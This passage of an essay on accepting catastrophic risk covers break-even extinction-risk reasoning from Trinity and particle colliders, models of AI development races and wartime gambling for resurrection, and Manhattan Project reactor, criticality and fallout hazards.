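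A bigger problem is that the inputs are guesses. Fear of a German bomb made the reduction in the chance of defeat look large, but the German programme was far behind, so the true reduction may have been close to zero. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered and Japan could no longer defeat the United States, so the case for testing depended on ending the war sooner. If that was expected to save 100,000 lives, the break-even risk of extinction was about 4 in 100,000, again counting only people then alive.

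Some physicists and officials also suggested accepting any extinction risk from colliders that is smaller than the risk from asteroids, which is roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent rejects this because an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. The break-even formula supports him, because an existing danger, whether an asteroid or an invasion, counts in favour of a project only if the project reduces it.

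### "Better dead than Red"

Compton said he would choose Nazi slavery over a chance of extinction. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference, for risking nuclear war over losing to the communists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials in an AI race could reason the same way and tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) repeats the warning and adds that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners.

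The last row of the table shows how an official could reach such a figure without any mistake in arithmetic. If the official considers defeat as bad as extinction, the break-even risk of extinction equals the reduction in the chance of defeat. A project that cuts the chance of defeat by 10 percentage points then seems worth a 10% chance of killing everyone. The total risk grows if several countries reason this way: two independent gambles at 10% give a 19% chance of at least one catastrophe, and five give 41%.

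Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to stay near Compton's threshold instead. Their history is unreliable. They date the fear of ignition to after Germany's defeat, which is three years too late. They also write that calculations put the risk below Compton's threshold, but the only evidence for this is Buck's article. Their comparison of the two attitudes still holds, since a 10% risk is more than 30,000 times Compton's threshold.

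Defeat in an AI race might be worse than defeat in an ordinary war, because superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable. If it came true, defeat would harm every later generation as well as the one that lost. But they point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators at home. Victory would then cause some of the same harm as defeat, which reduces the benefit of racing.

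The main objection to equating defeat with extinction is that people can survive a conquest. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) model two powers deciding whether to keep an agreement on AI. For simplicity, the model treats losing the race as equal to catastrophe, but they think states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. This preference would lower the risk of extinction worth accepting to avoid defeat. If defeat is a tenth as bad as extinction, reducing the chance of defeat by 10 percentage points justifies an extinction risk of at most 1%, not 10%.

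Aarne and Petrie conclude that the same correction could make a state more tempted to break the agreement. Without an agreement, a state that holds back while its rival races may be defeated, so if defeat is less terrible, holding back is easier to accept. Under a working agreement, holding back is already fairly safe, and a milder defeat mainly makes racing less frightening. Preferring defeat to extinction therefore discourages gambling only when there is no agreement.

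### When the safety argument is wrong

It is hard to show that a risk is below a limit as small as Compton's, because the calculation itself may be wrong, as in the example of the fuel plant. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for the overall probability:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. P(not A) is the *model error*, the chance that the safety argument is wrong.

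Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and thinks that even then the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is wrong and a catastrophe happens is therefore 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. The overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help.

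Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 may be optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though they know a patient's life may depend on the calculation. Sometimes the background theory is flawed. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but he left out radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.

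The strangelet calculation for RHIC took about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, more than a million times the annual risk of 2 in a billion that it was meant to establish. The physicists did misinterpret their result. They wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, when their figure showed only that it was unlikely to destroy the Earth early in that period. *The Black Hole Case*, by the law professor Eric Johnson (2009), notes that the press had lost interest by the time Kent revealed errors like this. Johnson also cites the physicist Francesco Calogero, who complained that most colleagues he had consulted cared more about public relations than about presenting the facts with complete objectivity.

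Suppose the physicists' main argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. To meet Compton's limit, they would have needed to be confident that the chance of ignition was below 0.3% even if that argument failed. They could be confident of this for Trinity because the bomb was both too weak and too cool to start the reaction. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of backup argument because an error in one argument need not affect another.

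Kent's limit is much stricter. With the same model error, the chance of catastrophe if the argument failed would have to be below 1 in a trillion, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number is little guide to the real risk, because the chance that a physicist has overlooked something is vastly greater.

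Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. They reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", that anyone could block a project by inventing a large enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. Model error also matters much less when the estimated risk is that large. If an official already accepts a 10% risk, an extra 1 in 100,000 makes no practical difference, and a larger mistake in the estimate could be in either direction.

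### Supreme emergency

The calculations so far count everyone's deaths equally, but a wartime government may care mainly about its own people, which can greatly raise the risk it accepts. Suppose that defeat would kill a tenth of the 135 million Americans alive in 1942. That is 10% of the deaths extinction would cause in the United States, but only about 0.6% of the deaths it would cause worldwide. If taking the risk lowers the chance of defeat by 10 percentage points, the break-even risk of extinction is 1% when only American deaths count and 0.06% when all deaths do.

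In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a government may override the rights of innocent people to save its own community only in a *supreme emergency*. The danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, as Nazi conquest was, so an ordinary defeat does not qualify. Walzer thought such an emergency could excuse the British bombing of German cities while Britain had no other way to strike back, but not the bombing that continued once victory was in sight. He also rejected the atomic bombing of Japan, since by 1945 Japan posed no such threat.

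Walzer's main examples were enemy civilians, whereas a burning atmosphere would also have killed people in neutral countries. But Walzer took the term "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill, who used it in December 1939 when arguing that Britain should mine Norwegian waters while Norway was still neutral.

At Compton's limit, there is a fair case for imposing the risk on outsiders. A farmer in neutral Sweden would have faced a one-off three in a million chance of death. British policy on radioactive waste set a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 a year for the people most at risk, so the farmer's individual risk would not have been extraordinary. The farmer also had something to gain from Hitler's defeat. If the danger of a Nazi victory was imminent and there was no safer way to prevent it, Walzer's doctrine could plausibly justify imposing this risk.

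Walzer allowed a government to do terrible things because the survival of a political community matters so much. That argument cannot plausibly justify a 10% risk of extinction. In 1942, such a risk would have meant 230 million expected deaths, most of them in countries that the Manhattan Project was not defending. Every other community has the same claim to survive, and extinction would also destroy the community that the government was trying to save. People might be entitled to choose death over communist rule for themselves, but that gives them no right to make the choice for people in neutral countries such as Sweden.

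Only a real emergency can justify even a small risk of extinction, and the government that wants to take the risk usually decides whether there is one. The Americans had misjudged the German programme, and neutral governments could not object because the work was secret. For colliders, Kent proposed agreeing on acceptable risk limits well before any experiment and including experts who have no stake in it. A government could do the same for its weapons and AI programmes in peacetime.

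## Why a side that is losing takes larger risks

The break-even risk applies to a government that weighs the harm of defeat against the harm of a catastrophe. Leaders who expect to lose a war have sometimes taken larger risks than this comparison could justify. Political scientists often explain this by what defeat would do to the leader, while psychologists often explain it by how people react to losses in general.

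### Gambling for resurrection

A leader who *gambles for resurrection* takes a risky course because defeat already seems likely and only an improbable success could prevent it. If defeat will ruin the leader, a failed gamble leaves the leader little worse off, though it may do the country great harm.

*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) starts from the fact that a head of state knows much more about a foreign war than the public does. Voters therefore struggle to tell whether a leader is acting in their interest, and rewarding or punishing leaders for results can push some of them into risky choices.

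Goemans and Fey (2008) show in *Risky but Rational* that a leader may gamble even when everyone knows how the war is going. Leaders in their model care only about staying in office, which requires the support of most of a certain group. Suppose the group has 200 members and the war can end anywhere between 0 (total defeat) and 1 (total victory). Each member supports the leader with a probability equal to the outcome, so an outcome of 0.4 means a 40% chance of each member's support. The table compares accepting the expected outcome with taking a gamble that has the same average.

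| Expected outcome | Chance of staying in office without a gamble | Gamble | Chance of staying in office with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (losing) | Under 1% | Even chance of 0.2 or 0.6 | About 50% |
| 0.6 (winning) | Over 99% | Even chance of 0.4 or 0.8 | About 50% |

A leader who wants to stay in office should gamble when losing but not when winning. A losing leader would even accept a gamble that is bad for the country. For example, exchanging an average outcome of 0.4 for a 30% chance of 0.6 and a 70% chance of 0.1 lowers the average to 0.25, but it raises the leader's chance of staying in office to about 30%.

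How tempted a losing leader is to take larger risks depends on the political system. Goemans (2000) distinguishes democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes. *War and Punishment*, a book by Goemans, describes mixed regimes as made up of competing groups that keep a large part of the population out of power. Goemans (2000) finds that only leaders of mixed regimes are likely to be exiled, imprisoned or killed, as well as lose power, whether their defeat is moderate or disastrous. They therefore have little reason to settle for a moderate defeat. Democracies and dictatorships are more likely to withdraw from a losing war.

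The main example is Imperial Germany, whose leaders doubted by the end of 1916 that they could win the First World War. As Goemans and Fey recount, the conservative elite had refused to share power with the working class and hoped to reward it with conquered land and war indemnities instead. Many of them feared that a peace without such gains would bring down the monarchy. On 9 January 1917, Germany's leaders chose unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning, although they knew it would probably bring the United States into the war, which it did three months later. British leaders expected to win and could also reward their people by extending the vote, so they felt less pressure to gamble or to offer Germany a generous peace to end the threat it posed.

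German generals, industrialists and intellectuals said at the time that fear for the regime influenced the decision, which is good evidence that it did. But this is only one case, and Goemans and Fey admit that their model is hard to test statistically because historians rarely know exactly what leaders expected or wanted.

Unlike a submarine campaign, a technology that ended humanity would kill the leader too. Only a leader who expects defeat to be fatal has nothing more to lose by risking it. By the break-even formula, a leader who considers exile half as bad as death should accept only half the personal risk that a leader facing execution would. Debs and Goemans (2010) argue similarly in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders concede more readily when losing office has milder consequences.

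### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found a similar willingness to take risks in people who were not in danger of losing political office. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), they asked people to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble was worse on average, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% chose the certain 3,000.

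Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, usually what they have now or expect to have. A small loss hurts less when it is added to a large one than when it is the only loss.

Suppose that a government holds nine border provinces and can either give up four or fight on, with an even chance of keeping all nine or losing them all. Suppose also that the pain of a loss is the square root of the number of provinces lost. The pain of giving up four is then 2, and the average pain of fighting on is 1.5 (half of √9), so the government fights. But a government that already regards all nine as lost sees the same settlement as a gain of five. If the pleasure of a gain is also its square root, five certain provinces are worth about 2.2 and the gamble only 1.5, so this government settles.

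The two theories suggest different ways to stop a losing side from gambling. A promise of safe exile should make a leader less likely to gamble for resurrection, but under prospect theory it would do little to restrain a cabinet that cannot bear to lose the provinces. Time might restrain that cabinet if its members came to accept the loss, but it would not make defeat safer for the leader. Prospect theory also implies that advisers and ordinary citizens may want to gamble, whereas in Goemans and Fey's model the leader may gamble against the country's interests.

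They also differ about small chances of catastrophe. Kahneman and Tversky found that 83% of people would rather lose 5 for certain than face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, although they may ignore very small ones. Prospect theory therefore does not clearly predict that a losing government would accept a small risk of extinction, and it might even predict unusual caution. Compton's strict limit of three in a million could be an example of such caution. A leader who expects to die in defeat, and who cares only about survival, does not have this reason to be cautious.

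### How enmity changes a race

Both theories concern one side's choice, but a rival's choices can also make a dangerous technology more attractive. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

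A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain, *s* × *e* × *ε*/*μ*, equals the cost, *ε*/*n*. This gives

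*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams and *μ* = 0.5, calculated from this formula and the corresponding ones for teams that know more.

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

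War would raise enmity. Two companies competing for customers might have an enmity near 0.25, since each could tolerate the other's success. Two countries at war might have an enmity near 1 if each thought like the Cold Warriors who would rather be dead than Red. If neither side knew its own or its rival's capabilities, raising enmity from 0.25 to 1 would raise the chance of disaster from zero to 75%, even with the same technology and equally able engineers.

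These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend heavily on *μ* and on the model's assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If *μ* were 2, so that skill mattered much more than cutting corners, two teams that knew neither their own nor each other's capabilities would choose full safety even at maximum enmity. War could also change the number of teams. When *μ* is 0.5, five companies at an enmity of 0.25 would have a 60% chance of disaster. If two governments merged them into two national projects and enmity rose to 0.5, the chance would fall to 50%, but at an enmity of 1 it would be 75%.

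Weaker teams also take more risk in the model. When each of two teams knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*). At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses 0.25, and a team with a capability of 0.1 chooses 0.05. A weak team is likely to win only if its rival is weak too, and it lowers its safety level to improve that chance.

### What rivals know about each other

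In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, ignorance is always safest, and the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect who wins and uses the term *decisiveness* for how much a lead matters. A state that leads by 0.1 in performance has about a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and more than a 99% chance when it is 50. States usually take more risk in a more decisive race because a small cut in safety is more likely to win it.

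Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the danger. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reached about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and more dangerous above that.

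Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly and discovered in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Overestimating a rival can speed up an arms race, but building more missiles is not the same as making each one less safe. The fear of a German atomic bomb is closer to the model. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

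A side that is behind does not always take larger risks. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A state that is bitterly hostile and not too far behind cuts corners on safety. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can backfire, because states may respond by using more dangerous versions of it.

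Secrecy can also make it harder for rivals to agree to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. This does not really contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest, because the teams in their model choose only once and never have to trust each other. When firms choose repeatedly, one that keeps holding back needs some assurance that its rival is doing the same.

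Rivals may race even without hostility. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. They find that firms put a larger share of their resources into speed when there are more competitors, and that in a large enough market firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it dropped out, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that waiting is normally sensible when a mistake would do serious harm, but loses much of its value when the winner takes everything.

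A firm in this position resembles a leader gambling for resurrection, since holding back does not protect it from ruin. Unlike such a leader, the firm can be in this position without losing, as long as it believes that others will take the risk anyway.

### An experiment with a small race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race by pairing participants recruited online as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

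A player who chose Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out their earnings from the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer this setback, and its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. This follows the earlier model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where the risk also falls only on the unsafe player.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected attitudes to risk, measured by a separate choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels. They chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, a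 condition the researchers added later.

Players could judge the risk correctly and still choose Unsafe often. In a typical nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn about £1.18 each. At a maximum risk of 90%, two who always chose Unsafe would expect about £0.14 each. But a player who chose Unsafe once against an always-safe rival would win the whole prize with a 10% chance of a setback, and could expect about £1.99.

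The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and the clearest was that players tended to follow their rival. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The link was weaker in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, where it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

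The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but this difference was significant only when the analysis accounted for the player's first move (*p* = 0.048, versus 0.113 without it). In a simpler version of the analysis, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Players' choices also depended on the whole history of their race, so these patterns do not show that one move caused the next.

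Participants received a fixed £2 and could earn a bonus of at most £5, so losing the race could not ruin anyone. The experiment therefore did not test gambling for resurrection. It also did not vary how hostile the rivals were.

A more serious limit of the experiment is that the risk was private. A player who lost the race could not suffer a setback, whereas a country that lost an AI race could still be harmed by the winner's mistake. Sharing the risk might make people more cautious, because they would be endangering others as well as themselves, or less cautious, because holding back would no longer keep them safe. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

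### Losing sides that held back

Losing sides do not always gamble. The German leaders who had chosen submarine warfare in 1917 launched a great offensive in the spring of 1918. After it failed, the army command told the government in September to seek an armistice. When the admirals planned a last battle against the British fleet in October, their sailors mutinied. Whether a losing side gambles therefore depends on the people who have to carry out the order as well as on its leaders.

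Germany had made thousands of tonnes of tabun, a new nerve agent that the Allies did not have, but Hitler never used it in battle, even when defeat meant death. Historians usually attribute this to fear of gas attacks on German cities and a mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve agents too. A gamble for resurrection also needs some prospect of success, and by then nerve gas may not have seemed likely to change the outcome of the war.

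Other cases fit the idea that leaders take smaller risks when they can survive defeat. The Cato Institute's *Why Putin May Endure* lists autocrats who kept power after military disasters, among them Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser after the 1967 war with Israel and Iraq's Saddam Hussein. Saddam had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s but did not use them in 1991 against the coalition that drove his army out of Kuwait. He stayed in power for another twelve years. Fear of retaliation could also explain his restraint, so the case does not prove the theory.

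Some states never enter a race they expect to lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but did not risk a race.

Fear of defeat can help explain why the Americans began the Manhattan Project in a hurry, but not why they were still in a hurry at the Trinity test in July 1945. By then, Truman faced no threat of defeat, exile or execution. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who wrote that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even when Germany was clearly going to lose.

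## Reactors, critical experiments and fallout in the wartime bomb programme

Apart from atmospheric ignition, the dangers of the Manhattan Project threatened its workers and neighbours rather than all of humanity. These dangers are easier to judge than ignition because some accidents did happen and officials recorded several of the limits they meant to keep.

### A reactor under a football stadium

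Before the project could make plutonium in quantity, Arthur Compton's laboratory in Chicago had to show that a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, could sustain a chain reaction. Compton chose a site in the Argonne Forest, about 25 miles southwest of the city, and wrote in a letter that conditions there would be better than on campus. But the construction workers went on strike in October 1942, and the building could not be ready before the end of the year. Enrico Fermi said he could run the pile safely in a squash court under the university's disused football stadium, and Compton agreed.

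Compton did not ask the university's president, Robert Hutchins. In a memoir quoted in the University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*, he explained that Hutchins, who had trained as a lawyer, could not judge the hazards and would have had to refuse for the university's sake, and that "this answer would have been wrong". According to Gosling, Compton also told neither Leslie Groves nor the committee in charge of the atomic programme. When they found out in November, Groves and a group of scientists that included Oppenheimer took several days to satisfy themselves that the danger was small. Nobody notified the mayor or other elected officials, as another University of Chicago article notes. Hutchins may have had "some vague notion" of the work, the physicist Robert Rosner suggests in WBEZ's *Did City Officials Know About The Manhattan Project's Work In Chicago?*

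The danger depended on how quickly the reaction could grow. Each fission releases neutrons that can split more nuclei. The ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the generation before is called *k*. If *k* is below 1, the neutron count rises and then levels off at about 1/(1 − *k*) times its level without a chain reaction, which is 10 times if *k* is 0.9 and 100 times if *k* is 0.99. If *k* is above 1, the count keeps growing.

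Fermi could estimate in advance when the pile would become critical. His group had already built about 30 smaller piles, and while the main one was going up, they removed the control rods once a day and measured the neutrons. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) describes how Fermi plotted a ratio that would reach zero when the pile became critical, and used it to predict that this would happen at the 56th layer of bricks.

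On 2 December 1942 Fermi had an assistant withdraw the last control rod in steps, mostly of a foot or less. Before each new step, he predicted where the neutron count would level off after the previous one and checked the prediction. Just before lunch a safety rod slammed into the pile because someone had set its automatic trigger too low. That afternoon the count kept rising without levelling off. Fermi stopped the reaction after 28 minutes, when it had reached about half a watt.

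The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes the other precautions. One physicist stood ready with an axe to cut the rope that held up an emergency rod, and three men on a platform could flood the pile with a solution of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Any one of the ordinary control rods could also stop the reaction. The pile had no shielding or cooling, but the National Park Service overstates this when it writes that the pile had "no safety features".

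Fermi also had time to react. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium fission emerge seconds late, and as long as *k* exceeds 1 by less than this fraction, the reaction needs these late neutrons to grow. Fermi calculated that the power would take some minutes to double, and Compton checked the calculation. At one doubling every two minutes, the power would have taken about 17 minutes to rise from half a watt to 200 watts, and about 42 minutes to reach a megawatt.

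Historians disagree about what a runaway reaction in the Chicago pile would have done. In a report by the Illinois broadcaster WILL, Richard Rhodes compares it to Chernobyl, while Spencer Weart thinks only the people in the room were at risk. Weart is probably right, because the pile was new, whereas the Chernobyl reactor had run for over two years at up to 3,200 megawatts and was full of radioactive waste. Every way of stopping the pile would have had to fail for a long time before it could contaminate a city.

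No nuclear regulator existed in 1942, but in peacetime a university would have expected its physicists to get the president's approval for the experiment, and they would probably have waited for the Argonne site to be ready. Building the pile took just over two weeks, so waiting might have delayed the result from early December to late January. The project moved the pile to Argonne anyway a few months after the experiment and rebuilt it behind five feet of concrete.

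People living nearby might not have had a say in peacetime either. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, finds that American law still leaves federal agencies largely free to decide whether their own experiments are safe enough.

### Stacking uranium and plutonium by hand

The bomb's designers at Los Alamos needed to know the *critical mass*, the smallest amount of uranium or plutonium that would sustain a chain reaction. Theory gave only rough values, so physicists put a neutron source beside the metal, added metal piece by piece and counted neutrons. Suppose the count is twice its original level with 5 kilograms in place and five times that level with 8 kilograms. The inverse of the count falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.2, and a straight line through these points reaches zero at 10 kilograms, the critical mass.

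This was Fermi's method, but a mistake with metal left much less time to react. Only about 0.2% of the neutrons from plutonium fission emerge late. If *k* exceeds 1 by more than that, the reaction no longer depends on them and can double in a tiny fraction of a second. It stops when the metal heats up and expands, or when someone pulls the pieces apart, but by then the people beside it may have received a fatal dose.

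*Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) describes how Los Alamos ran these experiments. Some assemblies shut down automatically if the neutron count rose too high, and some lifted the material into place with compressed air. Physicists built others by hand with no safety devices. People stayed in the room in either case, and four accidents followed.

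| Date | What happened | Fissions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 1945 | "Dragon", a machine that made brief bursts by dropping uranium through a gap in more uranium, produced a far larger burst than usual | 6 × 10¹⁵ | No injuries |
| 6 June 1945 | Water leaked into a box holding 35 kilograms of enriched uranium | 3–4 × 10¹⁶ | Radiation exposure, but no deaths |
| 21 August 1945 | Harry Daghlian dropped a brick onto a stack around a plutonium sphere | 10¹⁶ | Daghlian died within a month |
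| 21 May 1946 | Louis Slotin let a metal shell close around the same plutonium | 3 × 10¹⁵ | Slotin died nine days later |

The Chicago pile produced fewer than 3 × 10¹³ fissions in its first run, so the accident that killed Daghlian released at least 300 times as much energy.

In *Critical Assemblies* (2021), one of the experimenters recalls that during the war they built the Dragon in a few weeks and hurried through the tests because the chemists were waiting to turn the uranium into bombs. Slides published by the American Nuclear Society put the exposures from unexpectedly large Dragon bursts at about 25 rads, too little to make most people ill.

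They also had a clear warning when the physicist Robert Wilson watched a colleague stack cubes of enriched uranium and noticed that the only neutron counter had lost power. Once the counter was working, it lit up immediately, and Wilson thought a few more cubes could have been lethal. APS News' *May 21, 1946* (2014) reports that he complained furiously to Oppenheimer, but had to leave for the Trinity site the next day and let the matter drop. He later said it was still on his conscience.

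Daghlian was surrounding a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere with tungsten carbide bricks, which reflect neutrons back into the metal. He was working alone at night, against the rules, when he accidentally dropped a brick onto the stack. He pushed it off and took the stack apart, but he had already received about 510 rem, a dose that kills about half or more of people who go untreated.

Slotin was demonstrating how to lower a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over the same plutonium. Spacers would have kept the shell from closing, but he preferred to hold it open with a screwdriver. Fermi had told him he would be "dead within a year" if he kept doing this. The screwdriver slipped while several colleagues were watching. One of them saw a blue light and felt intense heat, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*. Slotin knocked the shell away, but he had received more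 than 1,000 rem.

Hutchinson and colleagues defend the experimenters against the charge of carelessness by pointing out that thousands of soldiers were dying every day in 1945 and that nobody could yet calculate accurately when such assemblies would become critical. This is a fair defence of the work done before August 1945, but Japan announced its surrender on 14 August, a week before Daghlian's accident. Daghlian may still have been working at a wartime pace, since the formal surrender did not come until September. Slotin's accident happened during a demonstration in May 1946, when the war could no longer excuse the risk.

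The physicists already knew how to work more safely. After Slotin's death, Los Alamos began running critical experiments by remote control and required written procedures, two independent shutdown devices, slow assembly and a prediction of the critical point beforehand. Fermi had taken most of these precautions in 1942, although he did not work from a distance. Hutchinson and colleagues report only one more fatal accident in an American critical experiment since the new rules were introduced.

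### Trinity's fallout

Nobody knew how powerful the first bomb would be. In the physicists' betting pool, Norman Ramsey reportedly chose zero and Edward Teller 45 kilotons. The official yield, 21 kilotons, was higher than many had expected (Chadwick 2021, *Foreword*). The yield mattered to the people of New Mexico because a larger explosion would create more radioactive material and carry it higher.

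The project tried to learn about fallout from a rehearsal in May 1945. Carr (2021) recounts in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that the scientists blew up about 100 tons of TNT threaded with tubes of radioactive liquid, and an estimated 98% of the radioactive material rose into the air. About three weeks before Trinity, Oppenheimer wrote that in his opinion nobody outside the controlled area would be "measurably exposed".

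This was weak evidence for such a confident forecast, since the rehearsal had only about 1/200 of Trinity's power. The scientists had also correctly predicted that Trinity's fireball would take up hundreds of tons of soil, and radioactive material that sticks to soil can fall back to the ground within hours.

The planners still prepared for an evacuation. The Army assembled 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles, and the base camp had room for 450 people. Teams of monitors would drive through the surrounding country and report their readings. Only Joseph Hoffman, who led the monitors, could order an evacuation.

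On 14 July, two days before the test, three of the project's doctors set the limits. They would tolerate an exposure of 75 roentgens, a unit of radiation, over two weeks, and would evacuate a place if the rate reached 15 roentgens an hour. A record of the meeting describes the hourly limit as "raised", so they had apparently considered a lower one. The two limits roughly agree. The radiation rate from fallout drops by about nine-tenths each time the fallout's age increases sevenfold, so if the rate was 15 roentgens an hour two hours after the explosion, a person who stayed outdoors would receive about 95 roentgens over two weeks. People who spent much of that time inside would receive less.

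In peacetime, from 1934, the American advisory committee on X-ray protection had recommended a limit of 0.1 roentgen a day for radiation workers, or 1.4 roentgens in two weeks. The doctors were prepared to let ranchers and their children receive over 50 times as much.

Rain on the morning of the Trinity test could have washed dangerous amounts of fallout onto a small area. Groves refused to postpone the test to another day because he wanted President Truman to know whether the bomb worked before negotiating with Stalin at Potsdam. He and Oppenheimer did delay it from 4:00 to 5:30 a.m. to let the storm pass, although more people would then be awake to see the flash.

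The Army had prepared two false explanations for the public. The first was that an ammunition dump had blown up. The second, for use if officials had to evacuate people, added that the dump had contained gas shells. Officials used the first, so residents did not learn that the dust settling on their land was radioactive.

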